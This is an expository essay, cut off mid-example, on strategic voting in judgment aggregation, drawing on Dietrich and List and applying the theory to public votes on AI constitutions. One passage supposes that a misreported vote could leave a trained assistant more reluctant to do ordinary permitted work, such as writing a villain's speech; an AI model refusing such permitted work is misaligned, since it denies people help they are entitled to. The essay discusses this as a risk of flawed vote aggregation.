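# Strategic voting on principles: when judgment aggregation can be manipulated

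## Votes on principles and the decisions derived from them

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no views on connected statements into one collective set of views. A court with several judges faces this task whenever it must give both a verdict and the grounds for it. University committees, expert panels and legislatures face it too. Some groups vote on the grounds and then derive the decision from the result. A member who cares only about the decision may then vote strategically by giving a false view about the grounds.

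### Principles for AI models

The same problem has recently come up in the training of AI models. An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train and guide a model. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes it as defining what the system should prioritise, avoid and balance when a situation is complex or ambiguous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in *Claude's Constitution* that the text directly shapes Claude's behavior and is the final authority on the company's vision for the model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) objects that only democratic authorization can give such principles the legitimacy they need, however seriously a company takes the work. Written principles also make a public vote more practical. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily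 than the large numbers of separate crowdworker choices used in another common training method. Such votes have already taken place, for example in the Collective Constitutional AI project, where participants could suggest principles and vote on them (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

People mostly notice how an AI assistant handles particular requests, though. A participant may care a great deal about one such behavior but little about the general principle on the ballot.

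### An example with 1,000 participants

Suppose that a company asks 1,000 members of the public how its AI assistant should behave. The case and all its numbers are constructed. The participants consider three statements:

- a: The assistant should help with any lawful task that does no serious harm.
- b: One-sided political writing does no serious harm.
- c: The assistant should write one-sided political text on request.

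All of them agree that c holds if and only if a and b both hold. (This takes for granted that such writing is lawful. It also sets aside anyone who would want c on some other ground, such as free speech, while thinking the writing harmful.)

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Franz Dietrich and Christian List provide terms for describing cases like this one. Their work is the core of the theory of strategic voting on judgments.

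A *proposition* is a statement that someone can accept or reject. Here a and b are the *premises*, the propositions that participants offer as reasons, and c is the *conclusion*, the decision that depends on them. The *connection rule* is the statement "c if and only if a and b". It is also a proposition, so a participant could reject it, though nobody in the example does. The *agenda* is the set of propositions the group must judge, together with their negations. In the example, its eight members are a, b, c, the connection rule, and the negation of each.

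A *judgment set* is the set of propositions that a person or the group accepts. Dietrich and List mostly work with individual judgment sets that are complete, meaning that the person accepts either each proposition or its negation, and consistent, meaning that everything the person accepts could be true together. For people who accept the connection rule, only four judgment sets are both complete and consistent: accepting a, b and c; accepting a alone; accepting b alone; and rejecting all three. No participant in the example sincerely rejects all three, but any of them could submit a ballot that does.

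A *profile* is the list of all participants' judgment sets. The example has this one:

| | a | b | c if and only if a and b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 participants | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| 330 participants | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| 330 participants | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Votes in favor | 670 | 670 | 1,000 | 340 |
| Majority | accept | accept | accept | reject |

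An *aggregation rule* is a function $F$ that turns every profile of individual judgment sets $A_1, \dots, A_n$ into a collective judgment set $F(A_1, \dots, A_n)$.

### How the majority contradicts itself

The most obvious aggregation rule is a separate majority vote on each proposition. The bottom row of the table shows the result, which is inconsistent. The group accepts a by 670 votes to 330, accepts b by the same margin, and unanimously accepts that a and b together imply c, but it rejects c by 660 votes to 340.

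None of the participants has made a logical mistake. The majority for a and the majority for b overlap only partly, and the people in both are too few to form a majority. Any two groups of 670 among 1,000 participants must share at least 340 members (670 + 670 − 1,000), and in this profile they share exactly that many. The 660 who reject c are two groups of 330 that disagree about both premises and agree only in not wanting the assistant to write the text.

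Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, traces interest in the field to papers by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on how courts with several judges reach decisions. In a typical case, a court must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach. Another finds no contract, but thinks the defendant would have breached it had there been one. The third finds both. Each condition therefore has the support of two judges, yet two judges would rule for the defendant. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who saw the same problem in many other kinds of group, renamed it the discursive dilemma. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, on agendas with logical connections like these, no aggregation rule that treats all participants alike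 and all propositions alike can produce complete and consistent collective judgments for every profile.

Group judgments can also be inconsistent when members give numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no answers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures multiply out correctly. The group's median estimates are 106 thousand euros per worker and 26 million workers, which makes a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, but the median of the experts' own GDP estimates is 2,900 billion. The averages of the experts' estimates don't multiply out either.

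### Two ways of voting that avoid the contradiction

A group can stay consistent by voting on fewer questions. Under *premise-based voting*, the participants vote only on the premises, and the connection rule then determines the conclusion. In the example, a and b each pass with 670 votes, so the group accepts c and the assistant writes one-sided political text. Under *conclusion-based voting*, the participants vote only on c, and the group forms no collective judgment on a or b. With the same participants holding the same beliefs, c fails by 660 votes to 340, and the assistant declines.

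Each procedure reflects a view of democracy. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, associates premise-based voting with the view that a legitimate decision needs public reasons that the group has also decided on. Conclusion-based voting fits the view that people can agree on what to do even if they will never accept each other's reasons, and that they may keep those reasons private.

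It is easy to work out when the two procedures disagree. Write $n_{ab}$ for the number of participants who accept both premises, $n_a$ and $n_b$ for the numbers who accept only a or only b, and $n_0$ for the number who accept neither. With 1,000 participants, conclusion-based voting accepts c when

$$n_{ab} > 500,$$

while premise-based voting accepts c when

$$n_{ab} + n_a > 500 \quad \text{and} \quad n_{ab} + n_b > 500.$$

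Whenever $n_{ab}$ alone exceeds 500, both sums do too. So with this connection rule, premise-based voting can accept a conclusion that most participants reject, but it can never reject one that most accept.

The gap can be much larger than in the constructed profile, which has 340 supporters of c. If 499 participants accept only a, 499 accept only b and two accept both, each premise passes with 501 votes, and the group adopts a conclusion that 998 of its 1,000 participants reject. At least two participants must accept both premises, because adding the two conditions for premise-based voting shows that $n_{ab}$ must exceed $n_0$ by at least two.

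The direction of the disagreement depends on the connection rule. If either premise were enough for the conclusion, premise-based voting would be the stricter procedure. In List's example, all members of a legislature want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its rare species and some on religious grounds, but a majority rejects each proposed reason. Premise-based voting would then leave the habitat unprotected, even though the legislators unanimously want to protect it.

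### Misreports, disagreement and second thoughts

All of this assumes that people vote as they believe. A *misreport* is a submitted judgment set that differs from the participant's true one. Much honest behavior looks similar to an observer, so it helps to follow one participant, such as a member of the camp that accepts a and rejects b.

When she votes against b, she opposes a majority of 670, but she is disagreeing honestly, and the vote is meant to record such disagreement. Suppose she attends a public discussion before the vote, hears that one-sided leaflets rarely change anyone's mind, and comes to accept b. Her judgment set is now a, b and c. If she votes for both premises, she is still truthful, even though she would have voted differently a week earlier. She misreports only if she votes against something she accepts at the time of voting, or for something she rejects. For instance,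 if she only wants to stop c, she might vote against a while still believing it, which can work under premise-based voting.

A harder case arises because some people will be drawn to a and b but put off by c, and they can't keep all three reactions along with the connection rule. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, distinguishes between an initial disposition, which is the verdict someone would give on a proposition considered in isolation, and a view that the person fully endorses after some thought. A participant with these three dispositions has to overrule one of them. She might decide that c is acceptable after all, or that a was too sweeping because it would commit her to c. Giving up a premise because it leads to a conclusion one rejects is good logic, and if she has really stopped believing a, her vote against it is sincere.

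A voter who misreports their views could cast exactly the same ballot as a sincere voter, so vote counts alone can't be used to tell them apart. A surprisingly high vote against a popular principle is therefore weak evidence of strategic voting, at least without an independent way to find out what the participants think.

### Where the question came from

The theory of strategic voting is much older for elections in which voters rank candidates. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers every voting rule that allows all possible rankings, always picks a single winner and makes it possible for at least three candidates to win. Under any such rule, unless one voter dictates the result, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

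The theorem doesn't apply directly to votes on principles. It concerns voters' preferences, and a participant who accepts a and rejects b hasn't ranked the possible results. Dietrich and List point out that accepting a proposition is different from wanting the group to accept it.

List raised the question for judgments in the 2002 working paper, which deals with groups that decide one proposition at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding on later ones. In one of its examples, a member of a government favors more spending on health care but cares most about defence. If the government approves the health spending first, its earlier commitments will force it to reject an increase in defence spending. So she votes against the health spending, contrary to her real view, and gets the defence increase. The journal version with the same title, List (2004), warns of both this kind of strategic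 voting and strategic choice of the order in which the group considers the propositions.

Dietrich and List credit the political scientist John Ferejohn with observing informally, in a 2003 conference paper, that under premise-based voting, committee members who reject the conclusion can have reason to vote against premises they accept. In a draft of *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) still described the general question of which rules are open to manipulation as important and unsettled. The published version of 2007 gave an answer by splitting the question in two.

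Dietrich and List define manipulability in terms of opportunities. An aggregation rule is *manipulable* if, at some profile, a participant who disagrees with the group on a proposition could bring the group's judgment on it into line with her own by submitting a different judgment set while everyone else's stays the same. This definition doesn't depend on what she wants. Strategy-proofness concerns incentives, so applying it requires specifying what the participants want. A rule is *strategy-proof* for preferences of a stated kind if no participant with such preferences ever does better by misreporting than by telling the truth, whatever the others submit. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List extend the analysis to quantities such as GDP or the weight of an ox and find that many methods of aggregating these are also manipulable.

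## Finding the misreport that pays in a vote on premises

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List introduce strategic voting with a university committee of three members who must decide whether to give a candidate tenure. The committee considers whether the candidate is good at teaching (a), whether the candidate is good at research (b) and whether the candidate deserves tenure (c). Under the university's rules, c holds if and only if a and b both hold. The members sincerely judge as follows:

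| | a (teaching) | b (research) | c (tenure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |

The committee uses premise-based voting. If everyone votes truthfully, each premise passes by two votes to one and the candidate gets tenure, although two of the three members oppose it.

Suppose all three members are *outcome-oriented*, meaning each cares only about whether the group's judgment on c matches their own. (People with other motives may vote differently.) Does any of them gain by misreporting?

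### Each member's options

Member 1 can't gain by misreporting. She wants the candidate to get tenure and already votes for both premises, so any other ballot could only hurt the candidate's chances.

Member 3 thinks that the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and she opposes tenure. If the other two vote truthfully, teaching already has two votes and passes whatever she does. Research has one vote for and one against, so she is *pivotal* on it, meaning that her vote changes the result. She can cast four different ballots:

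| Member 3's votes | Result on a | Result on b | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a no, b yes (her true view) | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | yes |
| a yes, b yes | passes 3–0 | passes 2–1 | yes |
| a no, b no | passes 2–1 | fails 1–2 | no |
| a yes, b no | passes 3–0 | fails 1–2 | no |

Two of these ballots block tenure, and on both she votes no on research even though she believes the candidate is good at it. If she votes no on both premises, that is her only false answer. The ballot in the last row takes two false answers, because she would also have to say that the candidate is good at teaching.

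Member 2 is in the same position with the premises swapped. She believes that the candidate teaches well, but she can block tenure by voting no on that premise. Only one of the two members has to misreport. If member 2 votes against teaching, that premise fails, and member 3 can vote truthfully on research with tenure still denied.

Under conclusion-based voting, none of them would have a reason to lie, since a member who opposes tenure can't make it less likely by voting for it.

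### A recipe that works without knowing the other votes

Member 3 could have chosen her ballot without looking at anyone else's. Suppose there are $k$ premises, $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and the connection rule is "c if and only if all the premises hold". An outcome-oriented participant can then follow a simple recipe:

- If you reject c, vote no on every premise.
- If you accept c, vote yes on every premise.

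To see why it works, take a participant who rejects c, and hold everyone else's ballots fixed. Let $v_j$ be the number of other participants who vote for premise $a_j$, and let $x_j$ be 1 if she votes for it and 0 if she votes against it. In a group of $n$ people, a premise passes if it has more votes for than against, so the group accepts c exactly when

$$v_j + x_j > \frac{n}{2} \quad \text{for every premise } a_j.$$

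Changing one of her votes from yes to no lowers the left side of one of these inequalities, which can make a premise fail but never make one pass. So if any ballot of hers would stop c, voting no on everything would stop it too, and she never does worse with this ballot than with another. By the same argument with the signs reversed, someone who accepts c never does worse by voting yes on everything.

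In any group of three or more, the recipe also does better than each other ballot in some cases. Suppose a group of 1,000 votes on two premises, a and b, and a participant who rejects c considers voting yes on a. Of the other 999 people, 500 vote for a and all vote for b. If she votes yes on a, it passes by 501 votes to 499 and the group accepts c. If she votes no, the vote on a is tied at 500, so both a and c fail.

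Game theorists call a strategy *weakly dominant* if it is never worse than any alternative and is sometimes better than each of them. (Dietrich and List's formal definition requires only that it never be worse.) In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List note that whether people act on an opportunity to manipulate will depend partly on how much they know about others' judgments. Here, an outcome-oriented participant has a weakly dominant ballot, so she could use such knowledge to predict whether her misreport will matter, but it wouldn't change which ballot she should cast.

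This depends on the answers being yes or no. With numerical estimates, a participant can overshoot. In the GDP example, suppose the panel of three experts multiplies its median estimates of output per worker and number of workers, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. Expert 1 believes that GDP is 2,900 billion and that there are 25 million workers. Reporting 27.4 million workers instead would raise the median from 26 million to 27.4 million and the panel's GDP to about 2,904 billion. But reporting 40 million would raise the median to 39 million and GDP to 4,134 billion, which is much further from 2,900 billion than the truthful result. So expert 1 needs to know roughly what the others have reported, while member 3 of the tenure committee can simply vote no.

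### When one premise is enough

With the rule "c if and only if all premises hold", anyone who accepts both c and the rule also accepts every premise. Under the recipe, supporters of c therefore vote truthfully, and only opponents might misreport a premise.

If a single premise is enough for c, the supporters of c are the ones who may have to lie. In *Judgment Aggregation*, a lecture for logic students, Endriss (2023) gives an example in which one participant rejects both premises, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Each premise gets one vote and fails, so the group rejects the conclusion, although two participants accept it. If the participant who accepts only the second premise pretends to accept the first as well, the first passes by two votes to one and the conclusion follows.

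Supporters of c still vote yes on every premise, and opponents still vote no on every premise. The opponents are now voting truthfully, since anyone who rejects c under this rule must reject all the premises.

List's legislators all want to protect a natural habitat but disagree about why. If they follow the recipe, they all vote for every proposed reason, including the religious grounds that most of them reject. They get the protection they all want, but with an official justification that most of them don't believe.

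### Why both procedures then reach the same decision

If everyone follows the recipe, premise-based voting leads to the same decision as conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List prove in their Theorem 5 that the two procedures are *strategically equivalent* on the conclusion for outcome-oriented participants when the connection rule makes c require either all the premises or at least one of them. This means that, whatever the participants truly believe, everyone has a weakly dominant ballot under each procedure such that the two sets of ballots lead to the same collective judgment on c.

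The proof is short. Let $m$ be the number of participants who accept c.

1. Under conclusion-based voting, voting truthfully on c is weakly dominant, because a vote for c can only help c and a vote against it can only hurt it. If everyone does so, the group accepts c exactly when $m > n/2$.
2. Under premise-based voting, the recipe gives everyone a weakly dominant ballot. If everyone follows it, the $m$ supporters of c vote for every premise and nobody else votes for any of them. Each premise therefore gets exactly $m$ votes.
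3. If $m > n/2$, all the premises pass, and otherwise they all fail. Since they pass or fail together, it makes no difference whether c requires all of them or just one. The group accepts c exactly when $m > n/2$, as it does under conclusion-based voting.

The theorem also covers participants who reject the connection rule, because the recipe depends only on their view of c. For example, an outcome-oriented participant who thinks one-sided political writing is harmful but wants an AI assistant to produce it for the sake of free speech will vote that it is harmless.

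Dietrich and List call the result surprising because other scholars had treated the two procedures as opposites. The result is awkward for people who favor premise-based voting because it provides public reasons for a decision. If the participants are outcome-oriented and follow the recipe, the group makes the same decision as if it had voted on c directly, and the reasons it gives may be false.

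It also weakens an argument from accuracy. When the premises are matters of fact and each participant is more likely than not to judge each one correctly, premise-based voting has the better chance of getting the conclusion right, under certain assumptions about how independent people's errors are. Suppose that two premises are both true and that each of 1,000 people has an independent 60% chance of recognizing each one. If they vote truthfully, each premise gets about 600 votes and the group correctly accepts c. But only about 360 people accept both premises, and hence c, so if everyone follows the recipe, each premise gets only about 360 votes and the group wrongly rejects c.

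The theorem has two important limits, though. One is that its proof covers only one particular equilibrium, and there can be others. An equilibrium is a set of ballots such that nobody could do better by changing only their own. Dietrich and List's summary of the theorem omits this limit, saying that the two procedures generate identical judgments in equilibrium. In the example of the AI assistant, each premise passes with 670 votes out of 1,000 when everyone is truthful. A single participant who switched to a misreport would lower one of these totals to 669, and the premise would still pass. So universal honesty is also an equilibrium, in which the group accepts c.

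One reason to expect outcome-oriented participants to follow the recipe anyway is that it can't hurt them and might help. That is a weak reason to lie in a large vote, and even a slight preference for honesty could outweigh it. The incentive to lie is much stronger in the tenure committee, where member 2 or member 3 could change the decision alone, so universal honesty isn't an equilibrium.

The equivalence is also limited to the conclusion. Premise-based voting produces a judgment on the premises too, and the recipe can make that judgment badly wrong.

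### What happens to the 1,000 participants

In the running example, 340 of the 1,000 people want the AI assistant to write one-sided political text on request (c). They accept both premises, that the assistant should help with lawful and harmless tasks (a) and that such writing is harmless (b), so they vote truthfully. Another 330 people accept a but not b. They reject c, so under the recipe they vote against both premises. The remaining 330 accept b but not a, and they also reject c and vote against both premises.

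| | Votes for a | Votes for b | Group's judgment on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes truthfully | 670 | 670 | accept |
| Only the 330 who accept a alone misreport | 340 | 670 | reject |
| All 660 opponents of c misreport | 340 | 340 | reject |

If all the opponents misreport, each premise fails by 660 votes to 340. The assistant declines to write the text, which is what 660 participants wanted. But anyone who reads the official result will conclude that the public rejects both principles, although 67% of the participants hold each one.

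The middle row shows that this distorts the results more than necessary. If the only people who misreport are those who accept a alone, c still fails and the result on b stays accurate. But the opponents of c would then have to agree on who tells the truth, whereas they can follow the recipe without coordinating.

### When the principles are the product

A false judgment on a premise can do harm in any group. If member 3 misreports, the tenure committee formally finds the candidate's research inadequate, although two of its three members think it is good. Dietrich and List mention that a group's judgments on premises can also set precedents for later decisions. Still, the committee's main task is to decide about tenure, and the misreport leads to the decision that most members wanted.

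A developer who consults the public on an AI constitution usually wants the principles themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for turning public preferences into a constitution and then fine-tuning a language model (training it further) to follow them. According to the summary in *C3AI* (2025), the organizers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained the model on the result. In such a process, the vote on a principle helps determine whether it reaches the model at all. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the approach a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern.

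If the company in the example believed its false result, it would leave out a, the principle that the assistant should help with any lawful task that does no serious harm. That principle covers far more than political writing. Without it, the assistant might become more reluctant to write a villain's speech for a novel or explain how to train for a risky sport, though hardly anyone who voted against a may have wanted that. The company would also start from a wrong premise if it later used the same results to decide about another behavior that depends on a.

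The harm this does depends on how closely a trained model follows any single principle in its constitution. In early 2025, *C3AI* described this as a question nobody had yet investigated. Even if the model hardly changed, the company would be telling the public that it holds views most of the participants reject.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns of a similar gap with a different cause. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.) People readily endorse abstract principles such as "be helpful" without having seriously considered them, and a model trained on such principles learns to satisfy something that people don't really value. The strategic voters in the example, by contrast, know what they think about a but vote against it because of what it would lead to.

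### Why checking ballots for consistency doesn't help

An organizer can't detect this misreport by looking for contradictory ballots, because the false ballot is consistent. Member 3 of the tenure committee believes that the candidate is a poor teacher and a good researcher who doesn't deserve tenure. On her false ballot, she changes only the research judgment, from good to poor. Both ballots fit the rule that tenure requires good teaching and good research. In Dietrich and List's standard model, participants can submit only complete and consistent judgment sets, so every misreport would pass this check by definition.

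Adding a question about c to the ballot wouldn't help. Member 3 would still have to lie only about research, because she opposes tenure and can truthfully vote no on c, which is consistent with her no votes on both premises.

The consistency check is more likely to catch honest voters than strategic ones. Someone who likes a and b but dislikes c, and hasn't noticed the conflict, may vote yes on a and b and no on c while agreeing that c follows from a and b. An organizer who discards this inconsistent ballot removes a sincere answer and keeps the strategic ones.

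Consistent majorities don't show that people voted honestly either. When the 1,000 participants vote truthfully on all three statements, the majority contradicts itself. If the opponents of c follow the recipe, each statement gets 340 yes votes and the contradiction disappears. An organizer might be suspicious of seeing only two kinds of ballot, 340 with yes on everything and 660 with no on everything. But 660 people who sincerely rejected both premises would have cast the same ballots.

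*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests a different test, which is to ask about the same principle in two equivalent wordings, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". People without a settled view may agree with only one, so the test could reveal answers they haven't thought through. But a strategic voter who wants to defeat a principle would vote against both wordings and look like someone with a firm opinion.

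## Establishing what participants want from the result

No one can tell from the ballots who is misreporting, so anyone assessing whether a vote is at risk has to ask who would gain from a misreport. Member 3 of the tenure committee can block tenure by denying that the candidate's research is good. She has this opportunity whatever her preferences, but she has an incentive to use it only if she would rather the committee refuse tenure and find the research inadequate than grant tenure and find the research good.

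Dietrich and List therefore give each participant a judgment set and a preference relation over all the judgment sets that the group might adopt. $A \succsim_i B$ means that participant $i$ likes $A$ at least as much as $B$ as the group's judgment set. The relation has to be transitive, so someone who likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $B$ at least as much as $C$, also likes $A$ at least as much as $C$. A participant doesn't need to have a view on every pair.

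We can't always infer participants' preferences about the result from their judgments, because someone may accept a proposition without wanting the group to accept it too.

### The owner of an oil company

Dietrich and List imagine someone who believes that carbon dioxide emissions lead to global warming but owns an oil company that benefits from low taxes on emissions. The taxes will go up if and only if the group accepts this proposition, so the owner wants the group to reject it despite believing it.

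In a simple majority vote on this one proposition, with no premises or connection rule, the owner does best by voting against it. This isn't manipulation in Dietrich and List's sense, since the lie moves the group's judgment away from the owner's own. So a rule can offer no opportunities for manipulation and still give someone a reason to lie. Even in a dictatorship, where the owner's ballot alone determined the group's judgment, the owner would submit a false one.

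A political consultant could be in the same position in the vote on the AI assistant. Suppose she thinks one-sided political writing does serious harm and the assistant shouldn't produce it, but having it do so would save her a lot of work. She rejects b and c but wants the group to accept both. Conclusion-based voting doesn't make her vote honestly, since she would vote for c.

How common such cases are may depend on the kind of proposition being voted on. Dietrich and List mostly treat accepting a proposition as believing it. They note that if accepting means desiring, it is more plausible that people want the group to accept what they accept. In the example, b is a claim about harm, while a and c are claims about what the assistant should do. Someone who accepts a "should" statement will usually want others to act on it, so judgment and preference seem more likely to differ on b.

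### From any preference at all to caring about one proposition

Dietrich and List describe several classes of preferences, each narrower than the one before:

- *Unrestricted*: any preferences can go with any judgment set. The oil company owner fits only here.
- *Top-respecting*: the participant likes no collective judgment set better than her own, but may rank the others in any way. For example, if she can't get exactly what she believes, she might hope for a result so strange that the company throws out the vote.
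- *Closeness-respecting*: she likes one collective judgment set at least as much as another whenever it is at least as close to her own. It is at least as close if it agrees with her on every proposition on which the other one does.
- *Closeness-respecting on part of the agenda*: the same, except that only the propositions in some subset $Y$ of the agenda count.

Closeness leaves many pairs of results unranked. For example, one participant might accept a and reject b and c. If everyone is truthful, the group accepts all three, agreeing with her only on a. If misreports defeat a, the group accepts b and rejects a and c, agreeing with her only on c. Everyone accepts the connection rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Neither result is at least as close to her view as the other, so a closeness-respecting participant could prefer either.

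This is why premise-based voting isn't strategy-proof for closeness-respecting preferences on the whole agenda: some people in that class would rather win on c than on a. (For closeness-respecting preferences, Dietrich and List prove that strategy-proofness and non-manipulability come to the same thing.)

Shrinking $Y$ makes the class smaller, because caring about fewer propositions settles more comparisons and so allows fewer rankings. If $Y$ contains only c and its negation, the participant is outcome-oriented and must like the result that rejects c at least as much as the one that accepts it. If $Y$ contains only the premises and their negations, she is *reason-oriented*, meaning that she cares only about whether the group's judgments on the premises match hers. She must then like the truthful result at least as much as the other, because the truthful result matches her judgment on a and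 the other matches her judgment on neither premise.

### Why reason-oriented participants can vote truthfully

Dietrich and List's Proposition 1 states that premise-based voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented participants, whether the conclusion requires all of the premises or just one.

The proof considers an arbitrary participant and one premise $a_j$, with everyone else's ballots held fixed. As before, the group accepts $a_j$ exactly when $v_j + x_j > n/2$, where $v_j$ is the number of yes votes from the others and $x_j$ is her own vote (1 for yes, 0 for no).

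1. If she accepts $a_j$, a truthful vote sets $x_j = 1$. Lying lowers the total by one, which can only turn acceptance into rejection.
2. If she rejects $a_j$, a truthful vote sets $x_j = 0$. Lying raises the total by one, which can only turn rejection into acceptance.
3. So on every premise where some false ballot would give her a collective judgment that matches her own, the truthful ballot does so too. The truthful result is therefore at least as close to her judgment set on the premises as any other result she could bring about, and a reason-oriented participant likes it at least as much.

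The proof doesn't use the connection rule. How she weighs the premises against each other also doesn't matter, because lying can't change the result on any of them in her favor.

Even if she also cares about the conclusion, she can't gain by lying as long as she puts the premises first and uses the conclusion only to break ties. A lie that changes the group's judgment on a premise makes things worse on what she cares about most, and any other lie leaves the conclusion as it was.

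Dietrich and List leave it as an empirical question whether real participants have reason-oriented preferences, and views differ. They report that deliberative democrats, who think that collective decisions should follow from reasons the group has settled together, often consider this the right assumption for deliberative settings. Economists tend to think that people in many settings care about outcomes. The voting procedure that deliberative democrats favor is strategy-proof in the settings they have in mind if they are right about motives, but open to the kind of misreporting shown in the tenure committee example if the economists are right.

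Both views have some merit for an AI constitution. Caring about the premises makes sense when they have consequences of their own, and they have many if a developer trains a model on the winning principles. Someone who has just defended a principle in front of other participants may also find it awkward to vote against it, though less so in a secret ballot. But most participants will experience only the assistant's behavior. Many probably care about both the principles and the behavior.

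### Caring about the premises and the conclusion

Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, study such mixed motives using the example of a five-member tenure committee. The candidate gets tenure if a majority finds them excellent in each of three areas.

| | Research | Teaching | Service | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | no | yes | no |
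| Bob | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carol | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Deniz | no | no | no | no |
| Enrique | no | yes | yes | no |
| Truthful result | yes (3–2) | yes (3–2) | yes (4–1) | yes |

Alice opposes tenure and can block it by voting no on research. Voting no on service wouldn't help, because service would still pass three to two. If she cares only about tenure, she should lie about research. But suppose she also wants the minutes to show that the committee shares her view of the candidate's research.

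A common way to model this is the *Hamming distance*, which is the number of propositions on which two judgment sets differ. A participant with Hamming-distance preferences wants the distance between their own judgment set and the result to be as small as possible, so every proposition has equal weight. If Alice is truthful, the committee disagrees with her on teaching and tenure, so the distance is 2. If she lies about research, the committee disagrees with her on research and teaching, and the distance is still 2.

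Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that premise-based voting is strategy-proof for participants with these preferences when there is a single conclusion, however much they know about the other votes. A participant can't gain a match on any premise by lying, so she could gain one only on the conclusion. To change the conclusion, she has to change the group's judgment on at least one premise where it agreed with her. She therefore loses at least one match and gains at most one.

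This protection is fragile. Alice gains exactly nothing by lying, and the theorem relies on her telling the truth in that case. If tenure matters even slightly more to her than the verdict on research, she does better by lying. Terzopoulou and Endriss also consider people who put the conclusion first and use the premises only to break ties. They too will lie if they know that their vote is decisive, though uncertainty about the other votes can stop them.

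### One principle and many behaviors

A principle in an AI constitution usually applies to more than one behavior. Suppose the company uses principle $a$, that the assistant should help with any lawful task that does no serious harm, to decide about five behaviors: writing one-sided political text, giving betting tips, planning crash diets, telling fortunes and scripting pranks. For each behavior, the premise $b_i$ is that it does no serious harm, and the conclusion $c_i$ is that the assistant should do it. Each $c_i$ holds if and only if $a$ and $b_i$ both hold.

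Consider a participant who accepts a but thinks that all five behaviors are harmful. She therefore rejects every $b_i$ and every $c_i$. The other participants have enough votes to pass every $b_i$, and the vote on a is so close that hers decides it. If she gives every proposition equal weight, she can count the matches:

| | One behavior | Five behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Matches if she votes for a (truthfully) | 1 (a) | 1 (a) |
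| Matches if she votes against a | 1 ($c_1$) | 5 ($c_1$ to $c_5$) |
| Net gain from lying | 0 | 4 |

If there are $k$ such conclusions, lying loses her one match and gains her $k$, for a net gain of $k - 1$. She is in Alice's position when $k = 1$, but she should lie when $k \geq 2$, even though she cares about the principle as much as about any single conclusion.

Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, use this kind of imbalance in a proof. Their agenda has $m + 2$ premises and $m + 2$ differently worded versions of a single conclusion. One participant may have to lie about as many as $m + 1$ premises to get the conclusion accepted. She then loses at most $m + 1$ matches but gains $m + 2$, so lying benefits her. The example also shows that the way the organizers write the agenda can affect what participants want. If they list one behavior in five wordings,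 a participant who counts matches will treat it as five times as important.

Most people don't give everything equal weight, of course. Let $w$ be the weight our participant gives to the principle and $u_i$ the weight she gives to the conclusion $c_i$. Some conclusions may also flip against her. If a fails, the assistant may also refuse to write a villain's speech for a novel, which she wanted it to do. Let $G$ be the set of conclusions that her lie brings into line with her judgments, and $L$ the set that it takes out of line. Her net gain is

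$$\sum_{i \in G} u_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in L} u_i \;-\; w.$$

Suppose first that only the five behaviors she opposes are at stake and that each has weight 1. If the principle has weight 3, she gains 5 − 3 = 2 by lying. If it has weight 6, she would lose 1 by lying, so she should tell the truth.

If the principle again has a weight of 1, and three harmless behaviors that she wants also depend on a, she still gains 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. With four such behaviors she breaks even, and with five she loses 1.

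When a principle governs hundreds of behaviors, a participant who values the principle itself still votes almost as if she cared only about the behaviors, unless she gives the principle a very large weight. If she gives principle *a* a weight of 1, opposes 40 of the behaviors that would fail along with it, and wants 160 of them, lying changes her payoff by 40 − 160 − 1 = −121. If she instead opposes 160 and wants 40, she gains 119 by lying.

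Broad principles don't always invite misreports. Someone who sincerely accepts a broad principle will probably like most of what follows from it, so if they considered every behavior it implies, they should usually prefer to vote honestly. But nobody goes through hundreds of behaviors before voting. A broad principle is therefore most at risk when a few controversial applications get most of the attention. If the public debate has been about five unpopular behaviors, participants may count those five and forget the rest, and those who vote against the principle may later regret what they lost.

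### Participants who only want the group to be right

People who only want the group to get the right answer may still misreport their judgments. Dietrich and List treat such people as closeness-respecting, because someone who is sure of her own judgments will think that the group is closer to the truth the more it agrees with her.

A less confident participant will see the other votes as evidence. She knows that her vote changes the result only when it is pivotal, so she should vote as if it were. Bozbay (2015), in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, credits this observation to a 1996 paper by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks. This reasoning can lead people to vote against their own information even when they all share the same goal.

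In a constructed example, the three members of a tenure committee all want to grant tenure if and only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research. Before seeing any evidence, they give the candidate a 50% chance of being good at each, independently of the other. Each member has separate evidence on each question, which is correct 60% of the time. The committee uses premise-based voting.

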